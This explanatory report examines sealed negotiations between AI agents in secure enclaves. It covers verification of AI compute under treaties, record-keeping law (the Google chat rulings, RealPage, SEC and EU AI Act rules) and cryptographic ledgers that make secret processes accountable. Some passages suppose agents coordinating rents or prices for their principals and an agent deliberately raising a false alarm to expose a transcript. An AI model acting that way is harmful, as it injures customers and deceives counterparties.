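Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that rival states will never trust the same complex chip. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and Cankaya writes that they failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers, and the two sets of computers check each other.

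Suppose China is inspecting an American data centre.

1. China installs simple recording devices on the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside. They compute hashes of all the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building.
2. The Americans receive a copy of everything the devices send. They recompute the hashes from their own records to make sure that nothing else is getting out.
3. The Americans keep the full records.
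4. China later picks some hashes at random. The Americans must bring the matching records into an isolated room inside the data centre.
5. Computers belonging to each side check the records against the hashes, repeat the AI computation and look for violations.
6. A short verdict leaves the room only if both sides' computers agree on it.

If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the Americans fail the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, or the computers disagree, an investigation follows. The parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to examine physically. One is a splitter, made of two fused glass fibres, that copies a light signal. An inspector can check it with a microscope.

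Physical security provides much of the remaining protection. Guards and cameras monitor who enters and which devices they touch, and sensors scan for suspicious radio or sound signals that could carry data past the recorders. Each side also inspects randomly chosen components.

The design doesn't need to catch every violation, because a state that wants to cheat secretly can't afford to be caught once. Suppose one in a thousand computations breaks the rules and every check recognises a violation when it sees one. The probability that n random checks find at least one is

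1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 63% for 1,000 checks and 95% for 3,000, however many computations the data centre performs. Rare violations are much harder to find. If only one computation in a million breaks the rules, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of catching it. The method therefore suits a limit on large training runs better than a ban on a single dangerous use.

Cankaya's approach to secrets is nearly the opposite of conditional deletion. The Americans keep complete records on their own premises, and the hashes prevent them from changing those records later. Inspectors can re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater has to evade future tools as well as present ones. Only the computers in the isolated room need to erase the data they have processed.

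Under the draft, a failed check might result from cheating or from a faulty memory chip, and Cankaya says the two sides must agree beforehand on how to tell the difference. The draft covers only the data centres that the inspectors know about. The target is to keep the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has built the complete system.

The isolated room is also a way to check an agreement rather than reach one. It might be adapted for a mediator by having each side run the same model on its own computer and compare the answers. But each computer would then have read the other side's secrets, so neither could safely leave the room. The two delegations could watch someone destroy both machines, which is cruder than deletion in an enclave but much easier to trust.

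### Which secrets to trust to an enclave

The price of attack equipment should hardly affect the decision to use an enclave, because $159 and $1,000 are both trivial next to the value of an important secret. The harder part of an attack is getting to the right machine at the right time, or persuading the parties to use the wrong one. The table assumes that the parties use patched hardware and check the host's signature as well as the chip maker's.

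| Possible attacker | Is a present-day enclave adequate? |
|---|---|
| The other party, with no access to the machine | Yes, for most commercial secrets |
| A technician at the hosting company | For routine deals, but not for a secret worth far more than a bribe |
| The hosting company itself | Only if exposure would cost it more than the secret is worth |
| A government with power over the host or the chip maker | No |
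| A rival state that owns the machine | No |

Enclaves offer more than enough protection for a procurement agent's price limit, which interests few people and soon goes out of date. The name of the heat-resistant metal is harder to protect because it is short, useful to anyone and valuable for years. The metal's inventor should insist on a host with no interest in metals, preferably one that runs the talks on a machine chosen at random just before they begin, so that a bribed technician has little time to prepare.

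An enclave could be secure enough for AI laboratories in the same country to find out whether they would all accept, say, outside testing before a release, since a leak would only embarrass them. The laboratories should not give the mediator their research plans or the date when they expect to build a much more powerful model, because intelligence services would try very hard to obtain either.

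## Deleted negotiations and the duty to keep records: the Google chat rulings

An enclave that works perfectly can still get its users into legal trouble, because the law sometimes requires them to keep records that the enclave destroys. No court appears to have ruled on a negotiation that an enclave deleted. The closest precedents concern Google, whose employees sent one another chat messages that disappeared after a day.

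### What Google deleted

Google's internal chat program has a setting called "history", which was off by default for nearly all conversations. One-on-one messages sent with history off were permanently deleted after 24 hours. With history on, they lasted 30 days, and group messages lasted 18 months. Google had deleted chats daily since 2008, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*.

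In August 2020, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over the rules of its Android app store, the Play Store. Consumers, other developers and 38 states brought related cases, and James Donato, a federal judge in California, handled them together. In US federal courts, anyone who can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must preserve information relevant to it. Google didn't dispute that it had this duty from August 2020.

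A company in this position normally issues a legal hold, which tells employees to keep relevant material. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law re Chat Preservation* (Donato, 2023) describes how Google's hold worked for the roughly 360 employees it covered. Google preserved their emails automatically, and they could not override this. It could have done the same for their chats, but it left the daily deletion running. It told the employees not to discuss the case in chat, or to turn history on if a conversation turned to the case, and never checked whether they did.

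Many employees didn't preserve relevant chats. A former vice president kept chat history off throughout and could not say in detail which topics were relevant to the case. Another employee thought it was enough to save a summary of an important chat rather than the chat itself. The plaintiffs asked in April 2021 why Google had handed over so few chats, and Google told them about the deletion six months later. It didn't turn history on for everyone under the hold until February 2023.

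### What Donato told the jury

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for litigation because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order only what is needed to cure that harm. The court may impose harsher penalties only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the use of the information in the lawsuit. It may then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party.

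In March 2023, Donato found that Google had this intent. Employees had written about moving sensitive subjects to chat because chats disappeared. Google had left the deletion on without working out what turning it off would cost, and had chosen not to check up on employees. Donato ordered Google to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on raising the issue, and postponed any further penalty until he had seen more of the evidence.

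Epic's case went to trial that November. The *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California told jurors they had seen evidence that Google's chats "were deleted with the intent to prevent their use in litigation". The jurors were allowed, but not required, to infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google's case.

In the same court's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024), Donato wrote that the evidence would have justified making the inference compulsory, since the trial had revealed further misconduct. One employee, for example, had asked to turn history off so that there would be no "trail of us talking about waivers". Donato nevertheless took what he called the conservative approach and left the inference optional. The jury unanimously found for Epic, and an appeals court upheld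 the verdict in July 2025. It is impossible to know how much the instruction contributed to the verdict, because the jury also heard 45 witnesses and had more than 300 documents.

Donato faulted Google for continuing to delete chats once it had a duty to stop. He wrote that Google had been "perfectly free" to set up a chat service with any retention period it liked. At trial, he barred Epic from making arguments about Google's conduct before August 2020.

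### Two judges who imposed no penalty

The US government was meanwhile suing Google over its dominance in internet search, and asked for sanctions over the same practice. The Justice Department argued that Google could foresee the case by mid-2019, more than a year before the government filed it, and had a duty to preserve records from then on. On that view, Google had destroyed relevant chats every day for nearly four years.

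Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, but declined to sanction it over its deleted chats. According to BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024), he declined because he had enough evidence without the chats and because Google's intent was irrelevant to the monopoly claims. He did warn that any company that leaves employees to decide what to preserve "does so at its own peril", and that Google might not avoid sanctions next time.

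In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in a case about Google's advertising technology. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports her view that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable" but that she could rule for the government without sanctions.

Mehta and Brinkema could rule without the deleted chats because so much other evidence survived. ABA Journal reports that Google at first withheld tens of thousands of records as confidential legal advice, then produced them after a review. If the record of a failed negotiation in an enclave is deleted, there may be no other account of what the agents told each other. A judge would then find it harder to disregard the loss or to decide what the missing record probably contained.

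### The agencies' notice on disappearing messages

In January 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US competition law, changed the standard wording of their demands for evidence. The new wording explicitly covers collaboration tools and "ephemeral" messages (those that delete themselves). The Justice Department named Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as examples. It applied the change to grand jury subpoenas, "second requests" (the detailed demands for documents in a merger review) and letters asking companies to preserve evidence. The agencies presented the change as a reminder of existing duties and warned that failing to produce such messages could lead to charges of obstructing justice.

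The FTC's standard second request, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, defines messaging applications to include platforms for email, chats, texts and "other methods of group and individual communication". The agencies wrote this definition with people in mind, but it could plausibly cover two companies' AI agents exchanging offers in an enclave.

The Justice Department has since moved the announcement to its archive, with a general warning that archived material may be outdated. This doesn't change the duty to preserve records, which comes from court rules, case law and criminal statutes. The rulings against Google didn't depend on the announcement.

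European authorities also punish deletion. In June 2024, the European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because an employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection.

### When the duty would reach an enclave

If the inventor and the investor fail to agree and neither expects a dispute, they can let the enclave erase the session. US law allows this, because a court can penalise a party for destroying evidence only if the party had a duty to preserve it. Law360's *A Closer Look At Antitrust Agencies' Chat Platforms Guidance* (2024) cites a 2003 New York ruling for this principle.

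If the inventor later accuses the investor of theft and threatens to sue, both have to preserve whatever records remain, such as the attestation, the instructions they gave their agents and the budget. The investor must also keep its laboratory notebooks, which may be the best evidence that it discovered the metal independently.

The answer changes if someone could foresee the dispute before the session ended.

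| Situation when the enclave erases the session | Must the parties keep the record? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects a dispute, and no regulation requires a record | No | Settled |
| One side has threatened to sue over the same subject | Yes | Settled for messages between people, and courts would probably treat agents' messages the same way |
| An authority is investigating the subject and has told the parties to keep their communications | Yes | As above |
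| The agents are fixing prices, and only their principals know | Probably, if the principals can foresee an investigation | Inference |

A private contract doesn't remove the duty to keep records. The inventor could hardly complain about a deletion they had agreed to, but a regulator or an overcharged customer could, because they weren't party to that contract.

The duty to keep records would fall on the principals, since Rule 37(e) applies to parties to a lawsuit and an AI agent can't be one. They might argue that they had no control over a record neither could read, but they chose the program and could have chosen one that kept the record. A court would probably consider that choice when deciding whether they took reasonable steps to preserve the record, although no ruling on enclaves confirms this.

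The company that hosts the enclave usually has no duty to preserve evidence for other people's lawsuits unless a subpoena, contract or regulation creates one. But a court can order an AI company to stop deleting data when the company is itself a party. In May 2025, after The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI over copyright, a judge in New York ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the general obligation ended that September.

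OpenAI could comply by changing its systems, but an enclave's operator can't change the program during a session without defeating the purpose of the attestation. A legal hold therefore has to take effect between sessions. Suppose two companies hold sealed talks every month and a customer sues them after the third. They lawfully deleted the first three sessions. For the fourth, they would have to use a program that keeps a record or negotiate some other way.

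A summary would probably not be enough, and an enclave that releases only the words "no deal" preserves even less. Donato counted the employee who had saved summaries among those who failed to follow the hold.

### Would deletion fixed in advance show intent?

Companies that use an NDAI zone could argue that they never intended to hide anything from a court. They chose the deletion rule before any dispute arose, it applies to every failed negotiation, and it exists to stop the investor from taking the invention. If they didn't yet have a duty to preserve records, they don't need this argument.

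Once a party has a duty to keep records, automatic deletion gives it little protection. Google's chats were also deleted automatically, under a rule it had adopted years before Epic sued. Donato inferred intent from what people did afterwards, including the decision not to turn the deletion off. A principal who starts a new enclave session, knowing that the law requires a record, makes a similar decision.

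That alone doesn't prove intent. The committee that drafted Rule 37(e) made clear that even gross carelessness doesn't justify the harsher penalties. A company that overlooked its agents when it issued a legal hold might therefore face only measures to repair the harm. An email suggesting that the agents handle a topic "so there's no record" would be much more damaging.

The reasons for deletion would also matter. The inventor of the metal has a strong reason, unlike two retailers haggling over delivery dates. A court might ask whether a less drastic method, such as a sealed transcript, would have protected the secret. Donato criticised Google for failing to assess the cost of preserving its chats, so companies would be wise to write down beforehand why they need to delete.

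Criminal law can apply even earlier. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, punishes anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation, including destruction in contemplation of an investigation that hasn't begun. The statute might cover companies that chose an enclave specifically to hide a cartel from the authorities. Courts have not tested whether programming a machine in advance to erase a future record counts as destroying that record.

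### Archive copies and clean teams

Human negotiators delete records too, but their contracts usually make exceptions. Many NDAs require the recipient to return or destroy confidential documents when talks end. They often let the recipient's lawyers keep one archive copy as a record of what it received. They also tend to exempt routine backups and anything the law requires the recipient to keep. Any copies kept stay confidential.

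In the dispute over the metal, such a copy might help a court by showing whether the inventor had named the metal or only described it vaguely. But the investor's lawyers would hold the copy, so the inventor would have to rely on the lawyers' professional duties and the threat of a lawsuit to keep it confidential. An enclave removes that risk, but it also leaves the court without the evidence.

Merging companies use a different arrangement, called a clean team. They remain competitors until the merger is complete, so US law forbids them to coordinate prices or exchange sensitive information freely. Yet a buyer needs to know the target's prices, costs and customers to decide what it is worth. The clean team, usually outside advisers and employees who have no role in pricing or sales, studies the raw data, and lawyers check its summaries before the executives see them. If the merger fails,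 the companies' clean team agreement may keep team members out of competing roles for a time.

Courts have accepted such precautions. In *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth Group* (2011), a pharmacy company alleged that two merging insurers had used their talks to coordinate against it. The appeals court ruled for the insurers, partly because the pricing information they exchanged was general or averaged and had passed through lawyers.

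An NDAI zone resembles a clean team whose members forget everything if the merger fails. This helps competition, since nobody takes a rival's price plans back to the sales department. However, members of a human clean team can testify about what they saw, and the lawyers normally have copies of the summaries. If a competition authority later suspected that a sealed negotiation was a cover for fixing prices, it could question only people who had never seen the exchange.

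### RealPage: why the inputs matter

Even the complete final terms might not satisfy an authority. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, and that RealPage used it to help them raise rents. The recommendations were visible, but the alleged harm came from pooling the data behind them.

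Suppose, for example, that two landlords each let 100 flats at $1,500 a month. If only one raises the rent to $1,600, it loses 15 tenants to the other, and its monthly income falls from $150,000 to $136,000. If both raise the rent, each loses only three tenants and earns $155,200. A program with access to both landlords' plans can recommend $1,600 to both at the same time. Neither landlord has to see the other's data, and every lease looks like an ordinary contract. Running the program in an enclave would keep each landlord's data secret from the other, but it would not protect the tenants from the higher rent.

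The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains that the settlement separates the data used to train a pricing model from the data used to generate a recommendation. Mondaq, Baker McKenzie (2025) and Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) summarise the main terms as follows.

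- The software may not use competitors' private, sensitive data when it sets a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- It may not survey landlords to collect sensitive information, or report rental data to them for any area smaller than a state.
- A monitor supervises the company for three years.

The federal settlement included no fine or finding of wrongdoing, and it required a court's approval. It didn't end the litigation. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court approved payments to tenants in a private case. A group of states has argued that the federal settlement doesn't resolve its claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

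The Justice Department has taken the same approach to food producers. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes the department's filings in two private cases, one about turkey and one about frozen potatoes, in which producers had allegedly shared data through outside companies. The department argued that exchanging information can break the law even without an agreement on prices, and that using an intermediary or releasing only aggregated figures doesn't make an exchange legal. Its reading of the law doesn't bind the courts, and it took no position on who should win either case.

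Companies have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, partly because the guidelines didn't cover AI and algorithmic pricing. In February 2026, they asked for public comments on a replacement.

When rivals' agents meet in an enclave, an auditor needs to know what data went in, but may not need to see the figures. The enclave could record who supplied each dataset, what kind of data it contained and when the supplier collected it, and the attestation could show that the program rejects private data less than 12 months old. That would address RealPage's training rule without revealing anybody's rents. But a landlord could put a false date on a file, so someone would still have to compare a sample with the original leases.

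### Reporting a crime from inside the enclave

A human negotiator who discovers a fraud can tell the authorities, even if an NDA forbids it. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. The ban covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with a narrow exception for information obtained through legal representation.

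The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone was kept from reporting. Its first case under the rule, in 2015, was against the engineering company KBR, which had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no one this had stopped from reporting, but KBR still paid $130,000. In 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative.

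The rule protects individuals, and an AI agent isn't one. Suppose a company is for sale, and the buyer's agent leaves the sealed talks because the seller's agent showed it false accounts. The buyer's employees can call the SEC, but they know only that the talks failed. The agent detected the fraud but had no way to report it before the enclave erased the session.

It is unclear whether this arrangement breaks Rule 21F-17. The SEC has used the rule against companies that discouraged people from reporting what they knew, whereas an enclave prevents them from finding out. A company that used an enclave to hide evidence of fraud from its staff would be in a weaker position than one that used it to protect an invention. Employees can still report what they learn outside the enclave, such as a manager's instruction to the seller's agent to use false accounts.

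The designers could give agents a way to raise an alarm, but false alarms would expose honest users' secrets. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves a crime. An agent that catches 90% of crimes and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions would raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 sessions, only one of them real. If each alarm released the transcript, about ten innocent inventors would lose their secrets for every crime exposed. An investor's agent might also raise a false alarm deliberately to get the transcript released.

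A safer alarm would reveal only that an agent had raised it, and only to an authority. That wouldn't prove much, but it would give investigators somewhere to start, as a human whistleblower's first phone call often does. The authority could then ask the company for its accounts.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

Some agents may have to keep records even when nobody expects a dispute. The EU's AI Act requires logs from AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and it spreads the logging duties across three articles.

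- **Article 12** requires that the system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** puts the same minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its control.

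Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most of the negotiations discussed so far would fall outside these rules because Annex III doesn't include ordinary commercial bargaining, though it does cover some agents that deal with individuals.

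| Agent | Probably high-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| An investor's agent that evaluates an invention | No |
| A procurement agent that haggles with suppliers | No |
| A lender's agent that assesses a person's creditworthiness and offers a loan | Yes |
| An insurer's agent that assesses a person's risk and sets a life or health premium | Yes |
| An employer's agent that screens job applicants and negotiates with them | Yes, at least for the screening |
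| An AI mediator that applies the law to a dispute between two parties | Possibly, if it works in formal dispute resolution |

These classifications are inferences from the text of the Act, which doesn't mention negotiating agents. They also depend on the system's intended purpose. An agent that bargains with the lender for a consumer would probably not be high-risk, even though it takes part in the same conversation.

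An enclave that erased every trace of a rejected loan application would be hard to reconcile with these articles. But Article 12 requires a record of events and doesn't expressly demand every message. A lender might comply by logging the time, the model version, the type of data used, the result and any error, while deleting the applicant's bank statements. The log would need enough detail for someone to detect the risks the article covers, such as unfair rejections.

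The phrase "under their control" is also unclear, because a lender might argue that it doesn't control a log locked inside an enclave. But Article 12 applies to the design of the system, so a provider could not avoid it by building one that produces no logs.

Breaking the logging rules would not automatically count as destroying evidence in an American lawsuit. When the plaintiffs against Google pointed to document requests in other cases, Donato cited the drafters of Rule 37(e), who wrote that a separate duty to keep information doesn't necessarily create a duty to keep it for the lawsuit at hand. A lender could therefore breach the AI Act by erasing its logs and still escape an adverse inference in a US court. It could also keep its logs for the full six months and still destroy evidence unlawfully if it deleted them after an applicant had threatened to sue.

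## Making secret court orders accountable: proof without disclosure

A court can punish the destruction of a record only if somebody finds out the record existed. The plaintiffs suing Google took six months to learn that it was deleting chats, and an outsider might never learn that a sealed negotiation took place. Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem in US courts, where judges secretly authorise investigators to obtain people's emails and other data. The targets mustn't find out during the investigation, but the public needs a way to check that everyone involved follows the law.

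### Hidden records and hidden rules

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government classified some of the rules on surveillance as well as the surveillance itself, so the public could not see what an agency had done or what the law allowed it to do. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) proposed that an agency publish a cryptographic commitment to each record, then give a zero-knowledge proof that the record obeys the rules. Both the record and the rules can stay secret. The proofs are SNARKs, which are short and quick to check.

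The commitments go on a blockchain, so nobody can back-date a record. The scheme also provides what Goldwasser and Park call "accountable deletion", where an agency could erase a document but the document's commitment would remain on the public ledger as evidence that it had existed. An enclave that erased failed talks could leave a similar trace. In one variant, an agency can owe a fee that depends on the hidden contents, for example because a record breaks a regulation.

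Secret rules would be riskier if private companies wrote them. A company could validly prove that a contract obeys its confidential pricing policy even if that policy is to charge whatever its main competitor charges. Someone outsiders trust, such as a regulator, would therefore have to read the policy before anyone relied on the proof.

### From a judge's order to a company's reply

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) applies these tools to the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the main US law on obtaining data from technology companies. Under the act, an agency asks a judge for an order and presents it to a company, which can comply or contest it. The judge often seals the order and forbids the company to tell the target.

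Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests, had complained that courts forget about sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. People who don't know about an order can't appeal it, and companies and agencies seldom want to, so judges get almost no guidance from higher courts. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with details such as the kind of data and the suspected crime. Frankle and colleagues designed a ledger that can prove more than the cover sheet while revealing less. Participants can add signed entries to it, but nobody can change or remove them.

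1. The judge approves an order and posts a commitment to it, together with the date on which the seal expires. The judge may add some of the cover sheet's details.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data and a proof that the request matches the order. It then sends the request to the company.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request with the agency's commitment. It posts a commitment to the data it is about to supply and a proof that this is only what the order covers, then hands over the data.
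4. When the seal expires, the judge publishes the order and the random string used in the commitment. Anyone can check that this is the original order.

The proof in step 2 shows that a request matches an order without revealing either. Suppose the order covers the email address m. The judge picks a random string s₁ and commits to the address as H(m, s₁), where H is a hash function. The agency commits to the address in its own request as H(m, s₂), using a different random string s₂, so the two commitments look unrelated. The agency then proves that it knows the address and string used in each commitment, and that the address is the same in both. It needs s₁ to do this, so the judge writes s₁ into the sealed order.

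In 2016, the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under the accountability scheme, a forged paper order would have no matching entry from a court, so the forger would also have to steal the court's digital signing key to create one.

Linking a request to a particular order may reveal too much, such as which judge approved the surveillance and when. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, without showing which. Judges can also sign on behalf of a group of courts, because the existence of an order in a quiet district might warn a criminal gang.

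### Counting orders without opening case files

The courts use secure multi-party computation to publish statistics. A judge who issued nine orders for Google's data splits that number into twelve random pieces and sends one to each of twelve federal appeals courts. The appeals courts' servers combine the pieces from all the judges and reveal only the total. Even eleven of these courts together can't work out one judge's figure, whereas any two of the three organisations in the Danish auction could have read every bid. The drawback is that the calculation needs all twelve courts.

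The courts can also count how many judges issued more than ten such orders. This count would show whether a few judges approved most of the surveillance, which the total number of orders wouldn't show.

Frankle and colleagues measured how long the main steps take.

| Task | Size of the test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a figure, with every judge taking an equal part | 300 judges | Nearly 8 minutes |
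| Adding up a figure through twelve appeals courts | 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Creating a proof | Messages of 16 to 1,232 bytes | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two commitments match | Largest message | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that a commitment matches one of 100 others | Largest message | 0.04 seconds |
| Checking that a commitment matches one of 1,000 others | Largest message | 0.34 seconds |

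The researchers simulated all the courts on one computer, so the timings leave out communication delays between real courthouses. The 20 seconds also covers only the appeals courts' share of the work. Counting the judges above a threshold was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the larger tests. But the existing public reports on surveillance come out once or twice a year, so even an hour of computation would hardly matter.

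A bigger obstacle for private companies is the setup. For each kind of statement, somebody has to generate the proof keys from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court and other reputable institutions generate the keys together, which is safe as long as one of them is honest. Rival companies might struggle to agree on such a group. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026), a design for trading electricity between households, uses a newer kind of proof system that needs only a single setup for every kind of statement, so companies could adopt an existing one.

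### Which missing steps become visible

Anyone watching the ledger can see when a seal has expired and the judge hasn't published the order, or when a request lacks a valid proof. MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* (2018) points out that if a court decides to keep an order secret, that decision becomes public.

Other omissions are visible only to a participant. The company can tell if an agency posts one request and sends a different one, and the agency can tell if the company hands over data and posts nothing. Frankle and colleagues expect each to report the other to the judge, if only to avoid looking like an accomplice.

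In a follow-up called *SAMPL* (2019), Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues doubt that this would work. Agencies and companies may forget to post, and a company may fear retaliation if it reports an agency. The paper cites a Justice Department watchdog's finding that phone company employees had given records to the FBI after only a spoken or emailed request.

Panwar and colleagues therefore route every request and reply through an independent official, whom they call the enforcer. The enforcer knows the target only by a pseudonym and can't read the emails, but can check that their dates fall within the order. For 30 targets and 50 days of email, the cryptographic part of this check took about 10 seconds.

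They also object that a zero-knowledge proof shows only that an agency knows what an order contains, not that it complied. This is partly fair. The 2018 design calls for proofs of compliance, but the software the researchers tested proves only that someone can open a commitment or that two commitments match. It could show that the police asked about the right account, but not that the company held back emails from outside the permitted dates.

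Neither system detects when an agency and a company agree to bypass it. Frankle and colleagues rely on a judge to check later, when the data is used as evidence, that the ledger contains the right entries.

### One deal and one failure on a ledger

Negotiating agents could use a similar ledger. In the earlier example, a regulator caps the price at 6 million and two companies agree on 5 million. Suppose that negotiation is session 41, and session 42, between two other companies, fails.

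| Date | Public entry | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The regulator posts the rule: no price above 6 million | Nothing |
| 2 March | Session 41 opens and must close by 9 March; commitment to the companies' names | The names |
| 3 March | Session 42 opens and must close by 10 March; commitment to the companies' names | The names |
| 5 March | Session 41 closes; commitment to the result, proof that the rule holds, disclosure due in three years | That there was a deal, and its price |
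| 8 March | Session 42 closes; commitment to the result, proof that the rule holds, disclosure due in three years | That the talks failed |
| 31 March | Monthly totals: two sessions opened, one deal, one failure | Which session failed |

The two closing entries have to look alike, or anyone who knew that the companies were talking could immediately tell from the ledger who had failed. Both sessions therefore prove the same statement, that either there is no contract or its price is at most 6 million. The companies also pad their results to the same length, because these proofs reveal the length of the hidden text.

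A full contract would be awkward to handle this way because twenty pages might contain 50,000 characters, about 40 times the longest message in the 2018 tests. The companies could instead commit to a short sheet with the price, the names and a hash of the contract.

If session 42 had no closing entry by 10 March, everyone would see that two sessions had opened and only one had closed. The regulator could then ask for the names and an explanation. A server might have crashed, but the companies could not deny that the session had begun.

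The monthly totals need more care than the courts' statistics. Frankle and colleagues trust judges to submit true figures, but each company would have to prove that the result it reports is the one it committed to. With only two sessions, the companies in session 41 can also work out from the totals that session 42 failed, so publishing the totals once a year would be better.

### Disclosure after three years

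Three years later, the companies in session 41 publish the sheet and the random string, and anyone can check them against the entry of 5 March. The companies in session 42 publish their names, the dates and the words "no deal". This record never contained anything one side disclosed to the other, so the enclave can still erase the talks.

The inventor of the heat-resistant metal could use such a record to prove that the investor's agent had attended a session on a particular day. It would not show whether the inventor's agent had named the metal. The inventor would also have to accept that competitors will eventually learn who was talking to whom. The right delay before disclosure depends on the business. A price limit may be stale within months, but news that an investor once looked for heat-resistant metals could be useful for much longer.

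A regulator may not want to wait. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how an AI provider could open its public commitments to a regulator to show that it is behaving honestly. Companies could do the same with a contract. *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network that can unmask users in some circumstances, builds early access into its ledger. After a delay, the public learns which unmaskings were requested, why, and whether they succeeded, but never who the users were. Authorised outsiders can see selected entries sooner, with a proof linking them to the ledger the public already has.

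A company might refuse to open its commitment. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) argues that a government can force someone to open a commitment if it has the commitment and knows that the person can open it. The simplest proof in the courts' scheme would help establish that ability, because it shows that whoever posted a commitment knows its contents. But it shows only what the company knew on the day of posting, and the company could later claim to have lost the random string. The law would need a penalty for that, as it has for lost records.

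The ledger would also help protect the inventor against an investor who keeps returning with different budgets. Before a session starts, the inventor could require a proof that no earlier session involved the same two names, although somebody would have to check identities at registration.

### Judges have to take part and bargainers don't

There are about 900 federal judges, and their names are public. If the judiciary adopted the scheme, a court that posted nothing all year would stand out. Nobody has a comparable list of companies whose agents might negotiate, so nobody could tell from the ledger that talks had gone unregistered, and a voluntary ledger would mostly attract companies with nothing to hide.

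Checking the ledger at trial works as a fallback because the police eventually want to use their evidence. A similar check could work for contracts, since one side may ask a court to enforce the agreement, and the law could refuse to enforce contracts that are missing from the ledger. Failed talks leave no contract to enforce, so they are the easiest to leave out. Registration would be easier to enforce where companies already need an authority's approval, as for many mergers, or a licence, as many lenders do.

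A technology company also has little to gain from helping the police exceed an order, and it may lose customers if the public finds out. Two members of a cartel, however, both profit from keeping their agreement secret, so neither has much reason to report the other.

A negotiation also has no equivalent of the judge in the surveillance scheme. Frankle and colleagues trust only the courts to follow the protocol, and every later entry has to match something a judge wrote. In a negotiation, the two companies write both their agents' instructions and the contract. A proof that these match would protect the companies against a disobedient agent, but it would not protect customers. Protecting customers requires a rule set by someone other than the companies, like the regulator's price cap.

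A commitment proves only that the hidden document hasn't changed, and a matching proof shows only that two documents agree. If a judge approves an unlawful order, every later proof will still pass. Two companies could likewise commit to a contract that divides their customers between them and truthfully prove that its price is below the cap. An investigator could use the ledger to demand the contract and check that it hadn't been altered, but would still need a reason to ask for it and would have to read it.

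### Still a proposal

In 2018, MIT News reported that the team was exploring a prototype with individual federal judges. Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea once it was past the proof-of-concept stage. It is unclear whether any judge built one, but the federal courts have evidently not adopted the system as a whole. In February 2026, Senator Ron Wyden's office wrote in *Wyden, Daines, Booker and Lee Reintroduce Bill to Create Transparency* (2026) that courts issue hundreds of thousands of criminal surveillance orders a year and typically seal them indefinitely. The office's one-page summary of the bill (2026) adds that no official statistics exist for the most frequently used methods.

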